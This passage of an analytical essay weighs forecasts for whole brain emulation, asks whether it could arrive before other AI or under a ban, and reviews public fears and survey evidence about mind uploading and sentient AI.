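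2. **Scanning.** Serious research begins at a random point in the next 30 years. Success follows after about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
3. **Neuroscience.** Work on turning scans into running models begins at the same time as the scanning research. Its duration is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
4. **Arrival.** Emulation becomes possible when the slowest of the three is ready, so the date is max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

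In the scenarios where human brain emulation is eventually achieved, it arrives before 2053 in a quarter of them, before 2064 in half, and before 2080 in three quarters. The chance of it arriving before 2040 is 2.4 percent.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, wrongly attributes the estimate of a 50 percent chance by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom. The estimate almost certainly comes from the model that Sandberg published six years later, which has a median of 2064.

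Sandberg's forecast assumes that emulation eventually arrives, but in 20 percent of his scenarios computers never become good enough. Counting those scenarios as failures cuts the chance of emulation by 2064 to 40 percent and moves the 50 percent date to the early 2070s. Sandberg warned against taking the 20 percent seriously as an estimate of failure. He also left out the possibility that brains cannot be emulated at all, because he saw no way to put a number on it.

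The result depends heavily on how fast computers improve. An earlier version of the model used different historical data and gave a median of 2059. *Computing cost floor soon*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objected to the model's assumption that the cost of computing would soon reach a permanent floor. A later version includes a test that replaces the floor with a steady exponential trend. This pushed the median later, to 2115, because the trend followed the slow growth of earlier decades and missed the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg wrote that such changes do not alter his conclusions drastically, although this one moved the median by about half a century.

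More recent estimates of the computing power needed are lower. For their detailed case, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 700 times less than Sandberg and Bostrom did for a similar model, though their case has fewer compartments per neuron. If the lower figure is right, hardware will be ready sooner, and scanning and neuroscience are more likely to be the last obstacles.

The public would have the longest warning of the first human emulation if hardware were the last obstacle, as it was in 56 percent of Sandberg's scenarios. Neuroscience came last in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In the hardware-limited scenarios, the first human emulations are also expensive, because a million dollars' worth of computing can run at most one. When neuroscience comes last, there may be enough cheap computing to run many emulations at once.

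The model leaves out several things that could delay emulation. Its budget covers computing but not scanning, which dominates modern cost estimates. Sandberg calculated energy use separately and found that some scenarios need more electricity than the world was producing, but he did not include the cost of that electricity in the budget. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies that emulation depends on, so they can miss a slow one that delays the rest. For example, *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) lists a simulated body and environment as an essential technology, but Sandberg's calculation has no term for it.

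He advised readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because the inputs were largely his own guesses. The model is more useful for finding out which guesses affect the forecast than for predicting the year.

### Earlier promises

*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 proposal to reach AGI by emulating the human brain, which he thought would probably be possible by the 2020s or 2030s. He calculated that reproducing every synapse would take about 10^19 calculations per second, but that 10^16 would be enough if simpler models could reproduce the functions of whole brain regions. Hardware that meets the lower figure already exists, but no one has emulated a human brain, because computing power alone was not enough for researchers to work out how to build those simpler models.

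The neuroscientist Henry Markram made the most famous forecast in a 2009 talk in Oxford, saying that a human brain could be built within ten years. He already led the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, to simulate pieces of rodent brain in detail. In 2015 his team published a digital reconstruction of a piece of young rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The team had measured only some of the cells and connections and used statistical rules to fill in the rest, so the model did not copy any particular rat's brain.

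Markram's larger plan became the Human Brain Project, which the European Union backed from 2013 to 2023 with a planned budget of about a billion euros. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and a reorganisation the following year ended Markram's executive control. Expectations outside the project stayed high for some time. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) predicted that the project's simulation platform would map the human brain "down to a minute level of detail", and discussed which person to upload first.

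The project produced brain atlases, simulation software and EBRAINS, a shared research platform, but no human brain emulation. One respondent in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, said that the EBRAINS work had "ultimately failed to deliver" on its ambitious goals. The experts cited this kind of track record as a reason to think that emulation will not come soon.

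Markram's missed deadline is stronger evidence against confident dates than against emulation, because the Human Brain Project changed course before anyone had carried out his plan. But he was also trying to model mammal brains without a complete connectome or near-complete recordings for any of them, and forecasters today still lack both.

### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Central date for a human | Stated range | What the date refers to |
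|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Late 2040s | Up to 20 to 50 years later | A generic emulation, if small animals succeed first |
| Sandberg | 2064, if ever | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) | Hardware, scanning and neuroscience all good enough |
| Metaculus | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 | The first full emulation of a human brain |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 (10 to 90 percent) | A copy that behaves exactly like its original |

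The forecasts differ partly because they are for different kinds of emulation. The neuroscientists were estimating when a specific person's brain could be emulated, since the emulation had to behave like the original. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains, and he considers copying an individual's memories and personality a further, more speculative step. Someone could accept both forecasts and expect a generic human brain in about 2050 and a copied person in about 2125. The earlier date would then be the more relevant one for superintelligence through brain emulation.

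The forecasts also differ over how hard it is to go from mice to people, so the target does not explain all of the disagreement. The median neuroscientist put 60 years between the two, while Schons puts roughly 10 to 20. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. Schons considers this increase largely an industrial problem, which a large and well-organised enough facility could solve. The Human Brain Project is a reason to doubt that money and organisation are enough, though it began without the scanning methods that make him hopeful.

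Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who works on brain mapping at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that researchers have no consensus on what counts as a "good enough" emulation. Some want a model that reproduces brain activity, while others insist on biophysical accuracy. A looser standard could bring the date of the first emulation forward by decades without any change in the technology.

Funding matters just as much. Schons is forecasting what a large, coordinated programme could achieve, and nobody has yet committed tens of billions of dollars to one. A ten-year delay in funding would delay the emulation by ten years. Sandberg allowed for this by letting serious research begin at any time in a 30-year period. The survey asked neuroscientists only for a year, so it is unclear how much funding or help from AI they assumed.

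The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* think AI could speed up the work considerably. PATHFINDER, an AI tool that Google released in 2025 after the survey had closed, already cuts the human labour of checking traced neurons about 80-fold. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process, because chemistry and physics limit how fast anyone can prepare tissue or run experiments on living animals. If this laboratory work took up half of a 20-year programme, the programme would still take ten years even if AI finished everything else instantly.

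AI could save more time by making some of the experiments unnecessary. If it learned to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, researchers would not have to record every cell in a human brain. Schons's own date depends on this shortcut, so he may be underestimating what AI could contribute. But to learn to make these predictions, an AI system would need data from brains that researchers had recorded and then mapped. One such project, which recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish, has been under way since 2019 and has cost more than ten million dollars.

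## Whether brain emulation could come before other AI

Premise 3 describes a race to superintelligence, and AGI is only a stage on the way. Emulation could arrive after AGI and still lead to superintelligence first if other AI stayed at human level long enough for emulation researchers to overtake it. But forecasters mostly give dates for AGI, so a comparison has to start with those.

### The case for emulation arriving first

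The human brain is the only existing proof that a physical system can be generally intelligent. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that copying it would take very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". Builders of other AI may lack an essential idea without knowing it, and nobody can plan when such an idea will be discovered.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute now called MIRI, argued in a draft, *Intelligence explosion analysis draft 2 snippet 1*, that emulation depends mostly on scaling up existing tools such as microscopes, which might make it an engineering problem with a more predictable date. One reader objected that only the latest plausible date becomes much more predictable, because the earliest is nearly as uncertain as it is for other AI. Even a latest date is useful, however, because emulation could set a time limit on other AI. Sandberg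 treated it this way in a 2009 talk, saying that researchers who have not built AI by the time emulation arrives will have lost the race.

Other AI might not arrive by then if progress stalled or governments stopped the research. AI research has been through two "winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, so another stall is conceivable.

There are reasons to doubt that a brain can be copied without a theory of how it works. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that researchers have had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. In a reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, compares copying a brain without understanding it to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time. He says the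 fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time that way.

Byrnes thinks modellers need measurements of each part of the brain and an idea of what that part is for and how it might work. If he is right, emulation has to wait for theory as well as measurements, and people who build other kinds of AI could use that theory too.

### AI capability and AGI forecasts in late 2026

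Recent measurements show no general stall in AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. It was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long.

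AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some caution. As an outside check, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A lasting weakness in scientific judgement would slow AI progress and give emulation a better chance of coming first, but two cases are far too few to establish such a weakness.

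Forecasts usually put AGI decades before brain emulation. In July 2026, the Metaculus estimate for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and its estimate for the first human brain emulation was 2073. The 2026 memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and finds essentially no overlap with the dates for emulation.

Opinion was more divided a decade ago. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, reports a survey by Müller and Bostrom about which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors chose emulation, but 46 percent of those from AGI conferences did.

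The memo's claim that there is no overlap is too strong if the slow AGI forecasts are included. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median answer was 80 percent. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, and a group of forecasters with strong track records gave 2047. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s, is close to both years.

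Multiplying the two expert medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which leaves a 60 percent chance that it has not arrived. In Sandberg's model, emulation arrives before 2053 in about 20 percent of all scenarios, counting those where it never arrives in the total. If the two dates were independent, the chance of having emulation but no AGI in 2053 would be at most 12 percent. This excludes the chance that emulation comes first at a later date, but even people who expect AGI to take a long time should not expect emulation to come first by the early 2050s.

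Emulation is less likely to come before AGI because its date depends partly on progress in AI. Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leading researchers in brain mapping, argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in their field. If AI stalls, brain mapping would probably slow down too. It is therefore hard to combine the slowest AGI dates with Schons's date for emulation, because his shortcut for working out what neurons do probably needs some of the AI progress that would be missing if AGI came that late.

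The two groups of forecasters are also predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could miss that standard in a few occupations and still be good enough at research to build something more capable. Schons's standard for emulation is modest. The memo's author reads Schons's late-2040s forecast as describing a frozen emulation, which could not do a scientist's job, let alone become a better scientist. So where the forecast dates overlap, they refer to a very capable AI and a very limited emulation.

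### AI from partial knowledge of the brain

Research on emulation could also help produce another kind of AI first. Bostrom predicted in 2014 that attempts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI", his term for brain-inspired AI, before they produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind. He reasoned that a programmer might need only a few more of the brain's basic principles to build such an AI and could ignore the messy biological details.

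If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, an AI company could try the same method in an artificial network within weeks. A team working on emulation would still need a map of a human brain, the properties of its cells and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the practical applications of emulation research.

Salamon and Muehlhauser reported on a two-day workshop, held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, where participants considered whether to speed up emulation for the sake of safety. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at only roughly 14 percent if AI built from scratch came first. Even so, according to the passages quoted in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, their best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology.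 They expected this to, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare.

One reader of the workshop report doubted that brain-inspired AI would come first. He argued that a programmer with working models of neurons would still have to work out how to build intelligence from them, just like a programmer with transistors. Another reader replied that evolution had already adapted neurons for this purpose, and that brains show how to connect them. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably simulate the simpler parts before they can emulate a whole brain. The reply is persuasive for parts with a clear function that an AI system could use, but much less so for parts that are useful only inside a body.

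*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the spillover argument furthest. Emulating a whole brain requires solving many separate problems, some much harder than others, so the author expects a long period in which researchers can emulate only some aspects of a brain. By the author's rough estimate, a project that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problems does more harm than good, because AI developers can use the partial results before anyone has a human mind in software. A complete emulation could be very helpful, but a project is far more likely to stop partway.

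The author also considers a shortcut in which researchers use machine learning to fill the gaps in their model, but thinks this would make matters worse, because it is easier to train a missing component to be useful than to work as the human one does. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then become less like one as its non-human learning rules took effect.

How much this spillover matters depends on how much AI developers can still learn from brains. The 2026 memo estimates that investing $100 million in emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. That is a reason to worry less about funding emulation today, but it doesn't make emulation more likely to arrive first, since the estimate assumes that AI will succeed without much help from neuroscience. The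 spillover would become important if present methods stalled, because developers would then need new ideas and have good reason to take them from brain research.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes predicts that large language models will plateau and that AI with learning methods like the cortex's will follow. He nevertheless thinks the case against emulation research should not apply to mapping connectomes. His argument depends on dividing the brain into two kinds of system. The cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised circuits for innate drives, such as hunger and the social instincts that he thinks lie behind human morality.

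A map of the cortex would mostly record what an individual brain has learned, and would show much less about how it learns. Byrnes adds that small laboratory studies long ago measured most of what a large map could show about the cortex's basic circuits. But the circuits for innate drives contain a few thousand groups of neurons, each with a distinct function, and researchers carefully characterise only about ten more each year. A map would help them find the important ones sooner, which Byrnes hopes would help AI developers give their systems humane motives. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar case for mapping the deep-brain structures involved in reward, self-control and social behaviour.

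The post's author accepted part of this reply. The original argument was about projects that aim at a complete emulation, and the author was unsure whether mapping alone would help AI developers. Byrnes agreed with the main point about emulation projects. They disagree more about how much risk is acceptable. Byrnes would accept a small chance of speeding up AI for a good chance of making it safer, while the author doubts that anyone can reliably tell which projects offer those odds.

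Brain mapping could also affect whether emulation comes before other AI. If researchers already had a complete human connectome when they discovered the brain's learning algorithms, the discovery would advance both emulation and other AI. Byrnes thinks emulation might then come first by a year or two, given enough effort, secrecy and luck. He also lists reasons why it might not, including that a connectome leaves out information such as which genes are active in each cell. According to the memo, it is very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before AGI arrives, so the scenario requires slow progress in AI as well as fast brain scanning.

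If brain-inspired AI became superintelligent, that would not prove supporters of brain emulation right, though some might say it did. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts brain emulations and neuromorphic AI in the same category because both have a structure that closely resembles the human brain's. But a program that only borrows a learning rule from the brain does not emulate one. Today's AI already uses neural networks and reinforcement learning, both of which Bostrom counted among the known features of the brain, so if borrowing were enough, present-day chatbots would already be evidence for the emulation proposal.

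Brain-inspired AI would confirm a weaker claim, that studying the brain is a good way to learn how to build intelligence. People who fear the copying of human minds might not object to a program that contains no copied mind, and a law against emulation would not cover such a program.

The emulation with gaps filled by machine learning is a harder case, because each substituted part makes it more like ordinary AI.

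### Emulation after AGI

Rapid progress in AI has made emulation less likely to come first, but it has also revived interest in it. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) returned to the subject in Oxford partly because AI was advancing quickly. One hope was that emulation could provide software intelligence that shares human values. AI capable of most scientific work might finish the emulation research. The 2026 memo estimates how long that would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and funding were unlimited.

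1. **Finding the rules by which neurons change: 3 to 12 months.** Researchers grow human neurons, stimulate them, and then destroy them to examine their molecules. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. The optimistic case needs one batch to work out the rules and another to check them, while a harder case needs three or four.
2. **Testing on a mouse: 2 to 4 months.** At least one mouse brain has to go through the whole process, and the resulting emulation has to behave like a mouse. Each failure costs weeks or months.
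3. **Scanning a human brain: 2 to 4 months.** Technicians prepare the tissue, image it and reconstruct the wiring.

The steps add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's most optimistic total is about 6 months, which would require some steps to overlap, but by its estimate the work could easily take more than 12. The steps have to happen largely in order because nobody can test a mouse emulation without at least provisional rules for its neurons, and a team that scanned a person too early might destroy the brain and only then find that the scan had missed an essential molecule.

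A more intelligent planner could design better experiments and remove most of the human checking, but it could not make neurons mature or chemicals soak through tissue much faster. The memo's preferred method, expansion microscopy, swells brain tissue in a gel until the synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing four or five days of treatment. They could treat many blocks at once, so more equipment would shorten the scan, but by the memo's estimate the chemical preparation would still take several weeks.

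The timetable looks optimistic because of the equipment it requires. Scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, provided engineers can combine fast optics with a method of tissue preparation that now works only with slower microscopes. Finishing in four months would take 48,000, and finishing in two would take 96,000. According to the memo, manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, and it assumes they could build the rest while the experiments on neurons continue. AGI might organise such an effort well, but the factories would still need parts. A minimum of about a year therefore seems reasonable, and two or three years would not be surprising.

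A superintelligence might invent a quicker scanning method. The memo's author doubts it, because a scan has to extract petabytes of detail from deep inside the tissue and no known signal can carry that much out of a living brain. The possibility doesn't affect premise 3, because if a superintelligence is available to design the scanner, other AI has already arrived before emulation.

According to *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that continued for the year between AGI and the first emulation, AI would be able to handle tasks eight times as long by the time the emulation was ready. The emulation would start at human level and would cost far more to run than a person costs to employ. It could still reach superintelligence first if AI stopped improving at about human level, but the memo's author sees no reason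 why AI should stall at the point where it makes emulation possible.

### A ban on other AI

Governments might ban more capable AI but allow emulation. Emulation researchers could then take as long as they needed, provided the ban lasted. It could collapse if, for example, one country withdrew or a secret project succeeded. If the ban has the same chance p of collapsing every year, it survives n years with probability (1 − p)^n.

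If a ban began in 2026 and had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it would last 25 years, until shortly after Schons's optimistic date for emulation, would be 0.95^25, or about 28 percent. The table repeats the calculation for the later forecasts and for other levels of risk, which, like the 5 percent, are invented.

| The ban must last until | Years | 1 percent yearly risk | 5 percent yearly risk | 10 percent yearly risk |
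|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2051, just after Schons's date | 25 | 78% | 28% | 7% |
| 2064, Sandberg's median | 38 | 68% | 14% | 2% |
| 2073, the Metaculus estimate | 47 | 62% | 9% | Under 1% |
| 2125, the neuroscientists' median | 99 | 37% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

For an even chance of lasting 25 years, a ban with a constant yearly risk of failing would need that risk to be below about 2.7 percent. A real ban's risk would change over time, perhaps falling as governments got used to enforcing it, or rising as cheaper computers made the ban easier to break in secret. A strict ban could also delay emulation by taking away the AI tools that brain mapping increasingly relies on, and the ban would then have to last even longer.

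A ban that began after AGI would not need to last nearly as long. If governments allowed scientists to use human-level AI but prohibited anything more capable, emulation might take about 12 months by the memo's estimate. A ban with a 5 percent yearly risk of collapse would have a 95 percent chance of lasting that long, and even one with an expected life of only a year would have about a 37 percent chance. The ban would then have to last for more years while researchers made the emulation superintelligent, but this is still the most favourable scenario for brain emulation.

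Governments may never impose such a ban. The memo's author guesses there is a 10 percent chance that international politics would permit one, assuming emulations turn out to be useful for safety.

In their exchange, Byrnes and the writer of the post on harmful research disagree about how much AI could be delayed. The writer thinks a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could together delay it significantly, though nowhere near forever. Byrnes considers restrictions that strong extraordinarily unlikely. Stopping AI indefinitely would mean shutting down basic research everywhere, and he points out that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheaper is still legal in every country.

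He also expects researchers with new approaches to AI to present their work as the safe alternative to language models. That argument could help get brain-inspired AI exempted from a ban, which would allow work on emulation's closest competitor to continue. To help emulation come first, governments would have to ban brain-inspired AI while allowing the neuroscience that both depend on. They would also have to persuade a public frightened enough to ban superhuman machines that superhuman copies of people were acceptable.

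## What people fear about copied minds

The fourth premise is that the approach of a superintelligent emulation frightens many people. They might fear losing control to a superior mind, or losing their jobs to copies of one. They might worry that an emulation suffers, or that the scan kills the person being scanned. Some might feel that copying a mind is unnatural.

The kind of emulation determines which of these fears make sense. The entries in this table are judgements, since no survey seems to have covered the three kinds separately.

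| Fear | Mouse emulation | Generic human emulation | Person-specific emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Very little | Yes, if it can learn and someone improves it | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Loss of work | None | Yes, after training | Yes, as soon as it runs cheaply |
| Suffering in the computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Death of the person scanned | None | Little, if the donors have already died | Yes, if the scan destroys a living brain |
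| Unnaturalness | Some | Strong | Strongest |

A mouse emulation could not outwit its owners or take anyone's job, so the main reason to object to it is the mouse's welfare. A generic human emulation might do both if it can learn. A frozen emulation, which cannot learn, would be a poor worker and even less able to plot against its owners, but it might still feel pain. An emulation of a specific person also raises the question of what happened to the original. Mapping a brain's wiring currently requires cutting the brain up, so if someone volunteers while alive, people who regard the emulation as a new person will conclude that the laboratory killed the volunteer.

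Most people have a personal stake in the fears about control and work, but those fears concern the last products of the research. Campaigners who wanted to stop it while laboratories were still working on mice would have to rely on sympathy for the mice or on warnings about what would come later.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic tried to explain why some hazards frighten people far more than their death tolls would suggest. He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly each seemed. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce most of them to two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity.

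A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it, and unfamiliarity was less closely related to the regulation they wanted. Experts' ratings of risk followed expected yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did.

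Nobody seems to have asked people to rate brain emulation on these scales, so its position is also a judgement. It is clearly unfamiliar, because it does not yet exist for humans, few people have thought about it, and no one could see whether a computer was suffering. How much dread it arouses probably depends on the stage of the research. A mouse emulation has almost none of the qualities on Slovic's list, while a superintelligent human emulation has nearly all of them. Voluntary uploading is somewhere between the two, because the person chooses the danger and is the one it mostly affects.

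Slovic also argued that a minor accident can have large consequences if people take it as a sign that a poorly understood technology is out of control. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused few if any deaths but led to much stricter regulation and greater public opposition. So even if people are calm about brain emulation today, they might not stay calm after an event like a leaked recording of an emulated person begging to be switched off.

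### Attitudes to mind uploading

Most of the psychological research is about mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, which would require a person-specific emulation. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, gave 952 people a story based on Moravec's robot surgeon. A scientist takes in tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated the scientist's behaviour, including how far they agreed that it "should be illegal".

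The participants were 268 Americans recruited online, 381 visitors to a public library near Helsinki across two studies, and 303 people contacted through Finnish student associations. In all four samples, science-fiction enthusiasts approved of the scientist more, and people who cared more about moral purity (the idea that some acts are degrading even if they hurt nobody) condemned him more. People easily disgusted by sexual matters also condemned him more in the two samples for which Laakasuo and colleagues reported this test.

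These differences were modest. Among the Americans, each extra point on the seven-point purity scale went with about a quarter of a point more disapproval. Among the Finnish students, the increase was about a seventh of a point once the analysis also included sexual disgust. Everything the researchers measured explained at most about a third of the variation in people's answers. Disgust helped to predict who disapproved, but few people can have felt much of it. Participants rated how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were from 1 to 7, and the average ratings were between 2.7 and 2.9.

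Laakasuo and colleagues also varied whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and detected no difference. Only about 40 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In another experiment, it made no detectable difference whether the scientist's heart stopped or kept beating after his brain had shut down.

People who were more anxious about death approved of uploading slightly more, which suggests that some of them saw it as a way to survive. But the effect was no longer statistically significant in the final analysis. The paper also reports that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, but this result is doubtful. The paper describes a scale on which high scores mean acceptance of suicide, so unless the researchers reversed it before their analysis, the positive coefficient means that people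 who accept suicide were more accepting of uploading.

It is unclear why sexual disgust should matter. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), a news release about the study, Laakasuo suggests that digital people could reproduce by dividing, like amoebas, and would make sex obsolete. Most participants probably didn't think that far ahead while reading a short story about one scientist. A simpler explanation is that they had a general sense that uploading violates human nature. Government advisers can have such feelings too. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, cited his own repugnance when he condemned technologies of this kind.

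The same Finnish group later surveyed 1,007 people recruited online through Prolific. According to PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), approval of mind uploading was higher among people who would sacrifice one person to help many, and among those with a manipulative, self-interested personality. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, which reports the same number of participants and may use the same survey, found the least approval among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own lives mattered. PsyPost also quotes the researchers complaining that there is "practically zero public discussion" of the ethics of uploaded minds, and if they are right, most participants were forming an opinion on the spot.

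Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, gave people longer to think. They built a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*, and 128 Prolific users spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Before the stories began, 31 percent said they were very or extremely aware of mind uploading, and slightly more people favoured it than opposed it. The benefit participants mentioned most was staying in touch with loved ones. Participants also worried that brain-enhancing technology would widen the gap between privileged and disadvantaged people, a fear missing from the list of five.

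*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reported "a general opposition to future mind uploading technologies" in a nationally representative survey of 1,099 American adults. The survey was largely about the dangers of AI, which may have made the answers about uploading more negative.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that 36 percent of Prolific users had no religion or were atheists or agnostics, compared with 22 percent of a more representative sample. People who believe in a soul are more likely to disapprove of uploading, so studies that recruit through Prolific probably underestimate how many people object to it.

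### Support for bans on sentient AI and superintelligence

The survey on uploading was a supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, has run in the United States since 2021. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain, rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in late 2024.

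Support for banning superhuman AI is also high. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an analysis of 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023, reports that 63 percent would ban AI smarter than humans. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. Of those polled, 64 percent wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI or to wait until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

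None of these questions was about brain emulation. Someone who agrees to a ban on "sentience in robots/AIs" may be thinking of a film robot and might answer differently about a copy of a dying relative. AIMS comes closest with a question about moral concern for different kinds of AI. People expressed the most concern for "exact digital copies of human brains", and less for digital copies of animals. Their answers showed how much the copies' interests mattered to them, not whether they feared the copies.

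In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who supported bans and saw AI as threatening tended to care less about how AI was treated. Support for banning sentient AI therefore seems to come more from people who want protection from it than from people who want to spare it pain. A campaign against brain emulation could appeal to both groups, but they might want different laws. Those who want protection could accept emulations under strict human control, while those concerned about suffering might prefer emulations with legal rights.

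Measured support for a ban on sentient AI also depends on how pollsters ask the question and whom they ask. The main 2023 survey had a moral framing and found 62 percent support. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* reports 69 percent, apparently from that year's supplementary survey, which emphasized risk and safety. In 2024, support was 66 percent in the representative sample and 57 percent among Prolific users.

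Even the 66 percent is a share of only the people who gave an opinion. If a fifth of the sample had chosen "No opinion", for example, supporters of a ban would have been about 53 percent of everyone asked. In the same sample, 40 percent were not sure whether sentient AI was possible at all, so some of the people who wanted to ban it must have been unsure that it could exist.

Agreeing to a ban in a questionnaire also takes no effort. Respondents to the 2023 supplement said they supported public campaigns to slow AI down and would consider donating to organisations that work on its risks. Legislators would take more notice if those people did donate, or voted on the issue. There is no survey evidence that many people would do either over brain emulation, or even recognise the term.

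The response to Eon Systems' virtual fly is a small example of how people react to something that looks like emulation. Gizmodo's sceptical article, the videos of flies playing computer games and Mineault's correction show curiosity, amusement and doubt more than fear. But these reactions come from a few people who were already interested, and hardly anyone feels threatened by a fly or sorry for one. A virtual mouse that squealed would be a better test of how people react.

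So the surveys support a weaker version of the fourth premise. Many Americans say they oppose mind uploading and want to ban sentient or superhuman AI, but nobody has shown that brain emulation itself frightens them.

### Ethical objections from experts

Philosophers who object to brain emulation often worry more about harm to the emulation than about harm to people. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out suffering in a machine. Because software is easy to copy, one mistake could produce a vast number of suffering minds. He wanted researchers to refine the restrictions as they learned more.

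Metzinger proposed four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself as a self, and have states that feel bad. It must also be unable to recognise those states as representations, so that it experiences them as its own reality. Experts can argue about whether a chatbot meets any of these conditions, but a faithful human emulation that was conscious would probably meet all four, because the person it was copied from does.

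If the moratorium covered only human emulation, it might cause little delay, since most forecasts put the first human emulation well after 2050. But research on mice might also "knowingly risk" artificial consciousness, and Schons's timetable depends on emulating a mouse first. A moratorium that included mice would delay human emulation longer, because researchers could not start the mouse work until 2050.

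It is hard to say who would be breaking a rule against creating conscious emulations, because theories of consciousness disagree. On some theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so a good enough emulation would have it. On others, it depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and no emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. A neuroscientist who holds the second kind of theory could emulate a mouse and sincerely deny any risk that the emulation is conscious. Regulators would have to choose a theory or ban every emulation that would be conscious under any respectable theory.

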